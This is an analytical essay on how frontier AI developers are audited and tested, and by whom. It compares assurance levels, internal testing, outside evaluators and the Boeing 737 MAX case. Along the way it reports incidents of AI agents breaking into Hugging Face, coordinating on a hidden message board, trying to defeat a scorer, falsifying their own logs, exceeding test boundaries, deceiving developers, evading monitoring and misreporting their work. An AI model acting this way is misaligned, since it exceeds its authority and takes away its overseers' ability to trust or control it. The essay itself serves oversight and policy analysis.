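Even a well-chosen evaluator needs enough time and access. A public body with only three weeks and a chat window would learn little about a developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how confident the evaluator can be in the conclusion. The levels don't rate safety, so an evaluator could complete an audit at a high level and conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

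| Level | Access | Duration | Scope | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with the option to switch off safety filters; some internal information | Weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Months at least | One or more systems and wider company practices | $1 million or more |
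| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | The whole company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The whole company, including anything it might be hiding | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the evaluator takes on trust. At AAL-1, the evaluator relies heavily on what the developer tells it. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps in the paperwork, but it would miss a difference between what the developer recorded and what the developer did. An AAL-2 evaluator reruns a sample of the developer's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. It should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, though it still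 assumes nobody is deceiving it.

At AAL-3, the evaluator should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for a developer determined to cheat, and they think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

The independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1 the evaluator only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 the evaluator should be accredited, should not depend too much on one client's fees, and should observe cooling-off periods. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the developer must pay the evaluator.

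Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For example, they suggest "most advanced" could mean any company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

They wrote that practice at the end of 2025 was mostly below the minimum, and that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if companies and funders began to invest heavily soon.

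Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since taken part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's staff used the most capable internal models at all four companies and saw non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

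This work is hard to place on the scale. The assessment window lasted four weeks, which fits AAL-1. Examining the models a company uses internally and how it monitors them is closer to AAL-2. But METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents, and a full audit would also cover theft and deliberate misuse.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive in the literature. But it says nobody had yet proposed auditing how well the people involved understand the work, which could become a serious gap as developers hand more of their research to AI.

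### One release, three checks

Suppose a leading developer plans to release a finished model in three weeks. The developer needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether someone could steal the model's weights. It also needs an audit of whether it has followed its own safety framework.

Stein and colleagues would divide the biological test between evaluators. A private firm could run standard virology benchmarks with black-box access. A more serious attempt to get weapon instructions from the model, by retraining it or working with its internals, scores high on harm, uncertainty, cost and sensitivity. That should go to a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute or, in a country without one, to government-appointed specialists.

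In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues adapted the method to the narrower question of who should design a test. They too would give the white-box test to a public body, partly because its designers may need classified information. But for a study of whether people do better with a model's help, using only unclassified information, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to design some tests as well. So the same danger can call for different evaluators, depending on how it is tested. They assumed that such a study would be fairly cheap to develop, which looks optimistic after Active Site's novice trial. The developer in this example has no time to run one and would have to rely on an earlier trial.

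Under the assurance levels, a single private evaluator could do an AAL-1 test in the three weeks, with the safety filters off. It could then report that it had found no evidence of serious help within that time and with that access. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 for a leading developer, which takes months, so the evaluator would have to start long before the model was finished. It would probably hire biosecurity specialists as subcontractors.

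The two schemes disagree most about when to involve government. Brundage and colleagues allow for government auditors but think government involvement is likely to be necessary only at AAL-4, while Stein's method brings in a public body for the most dangerous tests from the start. Stein's approach seems better for tests that try to extract weapon instructions, because the results are themselves hazardous and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. However, Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances. A private evaluator can test whether a model gives good advice on laboratory problems without seeing anything classified. Someone still has to decide when ordinary laboratory advice becomes too sensitive for a private firm to test.

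Stein's method gives most security audits to private firms, and companies in many industries already hire specialists to try to break into their systems. But its exception for information that could harm the public may well apply to tests of whether a model's weights can be stolen, because a list of the holes in a frontier developer's defences would interest any foreign intelligence service. The choice of evaluator therefore depends on which thief the developer is worried about. An accredited private firm can probably judge whether the weights are safe from a criminal gang, but a public body that knows how hostile states operate has the better claim to judge whether they are safe from one.

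An AAL-1 audit would not help much, because a company can protect its public product well and still leave the servers that hold the weights exposed. An evaluator who studies only the product would miss this. An AAL-2 audit should find basic security failures in the areas it samples, but the evaluator must choose those areas. It could examine the developer's main data centre, for example, and overlook a copy of the weights at a customer's site.

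Under both schemes, the compliance audit would go to a private auditor. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028, so demand for these auditors should grow.

It is less clear whether the developer should choose the auditor. Stein's method allows this only for well-understood risks and standard procedures. Checking records against a policy is a standard procedure, but each developer writes its own safety framework, and the risks it addresses are poorly understood. That favours an appointed auditor, or at least public oversight of the choice. Brundage and colleagues would tolerate the developer paying the auditor at AAL-2, though they want the field to move away from this.

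The level of assurance may matter more than the type of firm. At AAL-1, an auditor can confirm that the developer has a procedure for approving releases, and at AAL-2, that staff followed it for a particular model. The auditor must then judge how serious a departure from the procedure must be to count as a breach. For example, if the developer ran every test its framework requires but finished one two days after approving the release, some auditors would call that a technicality and others a failure of the whole process.

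Dividing the work between several evaluators could also leave the developer as the only private party able to put the findings together. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole assessment, because weak security matters much more when the model is dangerous. But if a public body runs the biological test, it may classify the results. The lead auditor would then know how easily a thief could take the weights but not how much damage the thief could do with them. To avoid this, the government could give someone on the lead auditor's team a security clearance, or the public body could share a simple rating of the danger without the details.

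## Leaving tests to the developer

A developer that tests its own model can easily combine the findings, because it already holds the weights, training records and security reports, and its staff can discuss all of them without a clearance or a contract. Most voluntary codes let developers rely entirely or almost entirely on their own testing, and there is a reasonable case for allowing this.

### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

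Suppose a model gives a false account of what it did on a coding task. An outsider with black-box access can record the error and repeat the test. The developer's testers can also compare the model with last week's version, search the training data for similar cases, and ask the engineer who changed the reward (the score a model learns to maximise in training), so they are much more likely to find out why it happened and where else it might happen.

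Insiders can also start testing earlier. Outside evaluators usually get a model when it is nearly finished, and by then it may already have done damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were still under test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations at three stages (research, use by employees, and release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems and reach the internet. Few developers would let an outsider run that test on a working research cluster.

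Secrecy is another advantage, since dangerous results, such as working weapon instructions, stay inside one organisation.

Finally, the developer can act on a bad result the same day, whereas an outside evaluator without legal powers can only report it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after finding that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

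### The model OpenAI did not release

The best recent evidence for self-testing came a week after that pause. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said OpenAI wants a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but that a persistent model may also push past limits it should respect.

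The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, published in Japan Today, called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI had scrapped this version but would build later GPT-6 models on the same base. OpenAI planned to look for the cause itself and to reward the correct behaviour when training the next version.

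The decision risked harming OpenAI's business, since it came the day before the company's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's tests found a problem and its managers took it seriously. Sceptics could call the decision a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, seems right to reply that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which OpenAI would have known.

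Outsiders could confirm some of the background. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by inventing identities to deceive software developers. This made it quite believable that a successor would overstep its authority.

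But outsiders could not confirm from the announcement that GPT-6.1 was worse, or tell by how much. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not name them. The public also did not know what score would have been good enough.

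This began to matter in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. On most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model does what people intend), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been a big improvement on GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. To tell which, an outsider would need the scores of all three models on the same tests and the pass mark that OpenAI had set beforehand.

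OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that finding and for reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring. A company intent on hiding bad results would have left both out. Still, the Astra case shows only that a developer's own tests can stop a release. The public hears about a model that a developer holds back, but cannot count the models that the developer released and a stricter tester would have held back.

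### The conflict of interest

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company with the best model on the market wins customers, so a cautious developer loses business to its rivals. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, a developer that is behind has more to gain from ignoring a bad test result. No one has to lie, because a manager can simply decide that a borderline score is fine or that a slow test can wait until after the launch.

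Five days after the Astra announcement, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care and relied on releasing systems, then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster.

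Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. OpenAI also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both within the previous two weeks.

Robinson's account is one man's judgement of a culture. It carries weight because he supervised the documents through which the public learns about OpenAI's tests, but his complaint was about haste and thin safeguards, and it doesn't depend on anyone having faked a result. It also isn't directly an argument for outside testing. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes the two changes he considers urgent: more use of safety expertise from other fields, and new science to ensure that models behave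 well when nobody is looking. A developer could hire nuclear engineers and fund that science without letting outsiders test its models.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that the former employee also considered trying to change the company from within, but thought this next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. Speed is one of the main advantages of inside testing, but if he was right, it also makes it harder for the testers to win an argument.

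### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have been checking their own products for much longer than AI developers have, and the industry's worst recent failure led to several official inquiries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft design, but it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing joined a scheme under which it selected and managed these employees itself. It had about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

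The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two signals, so a single faulty sensor could now set it off repeatedly.

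The FAA left approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS largely to Boeing's delegates. The assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the tail's movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. The test was easier than a real failure, in which pilots would also face several other warnings at once.

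According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Four of the delegates knew about this and did not tell the FAA. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of one sensor would leave the aircraft vulnerable, but Boeing kept the single sensor.

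An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete system. Separate groups received fragments of information about it, and the FAA knew too little to assess it independently. The agency also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

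The House committee also found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. The FAA also handled the risk poorly. After the first crash, it estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

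Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA approves the individual delegates and assigns them advisers from its own staff.
- It must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command.
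- Managers who interfere with delegates face penalties, and employees of manufacturers who report safety problems get legal protection.

Like Boeing in 2016, frontier AI developers have most of the experts and nearly all of the information. Boeing's delegates at least had formal duties to a regulator, whereas an AI developer's testers usually work only for their employer. But Boeing's arrangement was worse than plain self-testing in one respect, because the FAA's certificate implied to airlines that a public authority had checked the aircraft, when Boeing had done much of the checking. When a developer publishes a system card about its own model, nobody is misled about who did the tests.

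### Narrowing the gap from inside

Boeing's delegates had the access and competence an evaluator needs, but the bad news did not reach anyone with the authority and the will to stop the aircraft. AI developers can address this kind of failure without bringing in an outside evaluator.

A developer could set up an internal audit team, made up of employees who examine the company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers they audit. The team could check whether the safety team ran every test that the company's framework requires, and whether the scores shown to the board match the logs. It can work year-round and see confidential material that the company would be reluctant to show an outsider.

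Internal auditors have caught serious wrongdoing. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting that its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The finance chief asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the board's audit committee. If she could have reported only to him, the fraud might have lasted longer.

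An internal auditor is no help if the board itself wants to launch, and is better suited to checking whether safety procedures were followed than to judging whether they are adequate. Difficult cases also have to reach the board. OpenAI has a safety advisory group and a board committee above its safety reviews, but according to its November account they "may" review and oversee decisions, so it is unclear who decides when they get involved.

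Developers can also separate testers from product teams by giving the testers their own managers and budget and not tying their bonuses to the launch date. This makes it harder for a product manager to pressure them. But separation inside one company has limits. Boeing reorganised its delegates after the crashes, and in 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the new structure left less room for interference but that the company could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. At an AI developer, testers who own company shares would also lose money if a release failed, whoever their manager was. If the separation goes too far, the testers lose contact with the engineers and, as a result, much of the knowledge that made them useful.

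Whistleblower protection helps when those channels fail. If the four delegates who knew about the simulator result had felt safe going to the FAA, the agency could have asked about it years before the first crash. But protection works only if someone inside knows about the problem, recognises that it is serious and is willing to speak, so it can't help with a test that nobody thought to run. Employees also need to know beforehand what they may disclose and to whom. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, a colleague with a worrying test result would want to know exactly which disclosures could get them dismissed too.

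Penalties for false statements discourage developers from inventing a score or hiding a known failure from a regulator. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over MCAS. The settlement came nearly two years after the second crash, and a jury later acquitted the only Boeing employee whom prosecutors had charged. Such penalties also apply only to statements precise enough to be proved false. A prosecutor might be able to disprove "the model took unauthorised actions in 2% of trials", but would struggle to disprove "the model met our safety standards". Unless the law also requires specific claims, a cautious company lawyer will recommend vague ones.

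These measures all make the company more likely to learn about problems with its models, but none gives the public a reason to accept the company's word on a close decision such as the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is because the company still chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and loses money if the model fails.

### Tests that need the developer

Some tests will need the developer's involvement, even if someone else judges the results. Only the developer can test a model throughout training, when a new version may appear every few hours, or watch how the AI agents its employees use at work behave. The developer also has to investigate the causes of a model's behavior, since that may mean retraining the model with one thing changed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers should have to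 document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. An outsider could judge such a document, but the people running the training would have to write most of it.

OpenAI is now trying out this division of labour. In November it signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work with its internal systems. They will get model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, and will also talk to the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

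Apollo's role shows how much an outside evaluator still depends on the developer. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

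Apollo can run its own tests for the second claim. It needs OpenAI's records of what it rewarded and what it changed along the way to check the first, and logs of what the models did inside the company to check the third. Apollo can look for gaps in those logs and question the staff, but it cannot go back and observe any of the agents' work that OpenAI did not record at the time.

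## Using private firms, non-profits and academics

Apollo and the three other organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November are all private, but their funding and work differ. METR and Transluce are non-profits and take no payment from OpenAI. Apollo is now a company with software to sell. Goodfire, also a company, studies what happens inside models. A developer could instead hire an accounting or assurance firm with long experience of checking records and controls. Academics and independent researchers often test released models without asking permission.

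| Evaluator | Independence | Competence | Capacity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist non-profit | Can refuse developers' fees but needs their goodwill | Strong on dangerous abilities and on how agents behave | Small staff, limited by donations | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Commercial testing company | May sell other things to the companies it tests | Strong, often in one field such as hacking | Can grow with investors' money | Whatever the developer agrees to |
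| Accounting or assurance firm | Paid by the client, under professional rules | Strong on records and controls, weak on models | Huge staff, few of them AI specialists | Used to handling confidential records |
| Uninvited researcher | Owes the developer nothing | Varies enormously | Small individually, large in total | The public product, or weights anyone can download |

### Specialist non-profits

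METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It used to concentrate on what agents can do at a computer. More recently it has also studied whether they do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice.

In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In May it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) disclosed that the terms of this test gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff approval over the published summary.

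METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals. The UK's AI Security Institute is also a donor, and the European AI Office pays METR a small amount for technical help. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models for research, engineering and tests. A developer therefore can't threaten to stop paying METR, but it could withdraw free use of its models and access to them.

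Staffing is another constraint. METR lists 25 technical staff. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads it, has written that it competes directly with AI companies for researchers, and that fundraising limits its hiring because of the pay those companies offer. She also says that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave, will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December with access to a handful of models. OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each member of the team. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which of its requests OpenAI turned down.

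Some non-profits take developers' money indirectly. Leading developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio and the universities of Illinois and Toronto among the recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Pooling the money makes recipients less dependent on any one developer, but no less dependent on the industry.

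A non-profit that takes no money from the industry may come to rely on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch, a research group that tracks and tests models, $22.7 million in October 2026. Such a donor has less reason than a developer to want a lenient result. But its priorities may change, and a non-profit with no other income would then have to shrink.

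### Commercial testing companies

Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly work against the people in charge of them. It tested OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024 and says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. In January 2026 it left its non-profit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Apollo Research (2026) said it expected demand for its work to grow and doubted that a non-profit could meet that demand.

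Apollo has since raised money from investors and is building software that monitors AI coding agents. It is offering the software first to leading developers and users of these agents, so it could end up testing a company that is also its customer. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its researchers. It has also reserved one of its three board seats (later two of six) for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. These directors could stop investors from pushing Apollo away from safety work, but they might not find out if a researcher softened a finding about a valuable customer.

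Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. That work should help Apollo find the right evidence when it assesses OpenAI's training in the new pilot, but it also gives Apollo some stake in the methods it is judging.

Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation and shouldn't count as an independent check.

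Other companies, such as Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), specialise in security. OpenAI named Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo as outside testers in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI had given its outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

Security testers now need to be able to contain the models they test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside testing partners. Such tests often lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. A small firm that is good at getting a model to attack systems may be much less good at confining it to the practice target.

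### Accounting and assurance firms

Accounting and assurance firms mostly examine the organisation that develops a model, rather than the model itself. In January 2025 Schellman, the assurance firm whose chief executive criticised the White House accord, certified Anthropic against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The certificate gives customers some confidence that Anthropic has assigned responsibilities and follows its procedures, but it is not evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

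The largest accounting firms have far more people than any specialist AI evaluator, and they have offices wherever a developer is likely to. They are used to sampling records, interviewing staff and keeping clients' secrets, and they can be sued for careless work. But their clients pay them, which is a long-standing conflict of interest in the profession, and most of their auditors would need specialists to judge whether a test of a model was any good.

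thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Yet ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying these assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an outside check of a developer's controls. Apollo and METR will check whether OpenAI can detect certain kinds of misbehaviour, which covers some of those controls. An accounting firm could check the rest, including who signed off a release and whether the required tests were done first. It could also lead the audit and subcontract the model tests to a specialist.

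### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is the fullest example of what a private evaluator can do inside a frontier developer. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a set of hacking exercises. Many of the exercises were impossible by mistake (the makers of the set put the share at 30 to 40%), and some agents that got stuck looked for a way to cheat.

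*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation METR carried out at OpenAI's invitation, and its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came on contract from Redwood Research. They had seven questions to answer about 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI asked them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

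METR took no fee, but its team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to analyse the data. The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had blocked access to the main model involved, even for its own researchers, so the team could not question it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

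The extra visits made a big difference. For the first two, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the team couldn't use them to work out how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team learned only then that a label they had taken for a project phase was the name of one of the leading agents.

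About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the exercises were scored, rather than to steal the answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, and they were trying to defeat that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place.

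Some agents risked their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Some also worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones the team found were small trials and easy to spot.

The investigators estimate that 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had published its pre-release test of Sol less than two weeks before the incident, but even a perfect test of Sol would have missed most of the danger.

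#### What the investigators could not see

The scope left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, and how the behaviour arose in training. The day before the first visit, METR had published its view that a thorough investigation should trace misbehaviour to its root cause and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. In August it established much of what the agents did, but little about why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would do it.

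The records were also incomplete. The team estimate that they had just over 90% of agents' activity on the board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored them, so the team could not rule out that agents had altered some, though they thought it unlikely.

The investigators also had far too much to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol produced over a thousand pages, overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The team did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-jokingly called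 the project a "slop-vestigation". A rival company's model might have been safer, but using one would probably have meant giving a competitor OpenAI's confidential data.

#### Who controlled publication

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report to OpenAI, and cut some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR could say whether the cuts mattered. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

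OpenAI also commented on the draft, and Wijk and colleagues changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating the cuts. They stand by their conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI, but their account is the best available evidence that an evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still feel pressure to please it.

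Outside investigators also depend on insiders who are willing to talk. According to thezvi, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been closely involved with METR's report. Employees are therefore likely to be more guarded the next time an evaluator asks questions.

### Researchers nobody invited

An uninvited researcher has no relationship with the developer to protect. In 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 on queries, told OpenAI what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor that OpenAI would have been unlikely to hire as a tester.

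Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI developers are far behind the software industry in how they treat such people. Software companies learned over decades to publish rules for outside testers, accept their reports and often pay them. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell, and the same flaw may affect several companies' models. The paper proposes three remedies:

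- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for people who follow the rules.
- Someone should set up a shared system that passes each report to every company it concerns.

Testers need legal protection because developers' terms of use often forbid what they have to do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more from day to day, because a lawsuit is unlikely but an automatic filter can lock a researcher out halfway through a study.

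US law only partly protects independent researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice counts as security research, and companies can still sue. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on getting around digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as companies' terms of use.

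The European code of practice goes further by having its signatories promise no legal or technical retaliation against the outside evaluators who get free access after release, provided that those evaluators meet certain conditions. For example, they must not deliberately endanger the public or misuse people's data. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Someone who opens an account and starts testing without being accepted into the developer's programme is in a weaker position.

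A person trying to get weapon instructions out of a model can claim to be doing research. Rules of conduct help, because a company can ask whether the person reported the flaw promptly and kept the dangerous details private. But they don't remove every risk. A software company can usually patch a bug before the researcher publishes, whereas a way around a model's safeguards may keep working, in some variation, long after the developer hears about it.

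Uninvited researchers also see only what the public sees. They are good at finding faults that show up when thousands of people with different expertise use a product. But they could not have found the message board, because the agents were running inside OpenAI.

### How much the market can supply

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the organisations that could audit a frontier developer, and the number depends on what the audit covers. METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, Irregular, Dreadnode and Vaultis have all tested frontier models or agreed to, but each covers only part of what an audit could include. No private evaluator appears to have published an audit that covers a frontier developer's models, security and governance together. METR's pilot with four companies came closest in breadth, but it dealt only with the risk from misaligned agents.

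AVERI, the institute that Brundage leads, promotes audits, works on standards for them and tries out methods, such as the double-blind test in August, but it does not offer itself as an auditor.

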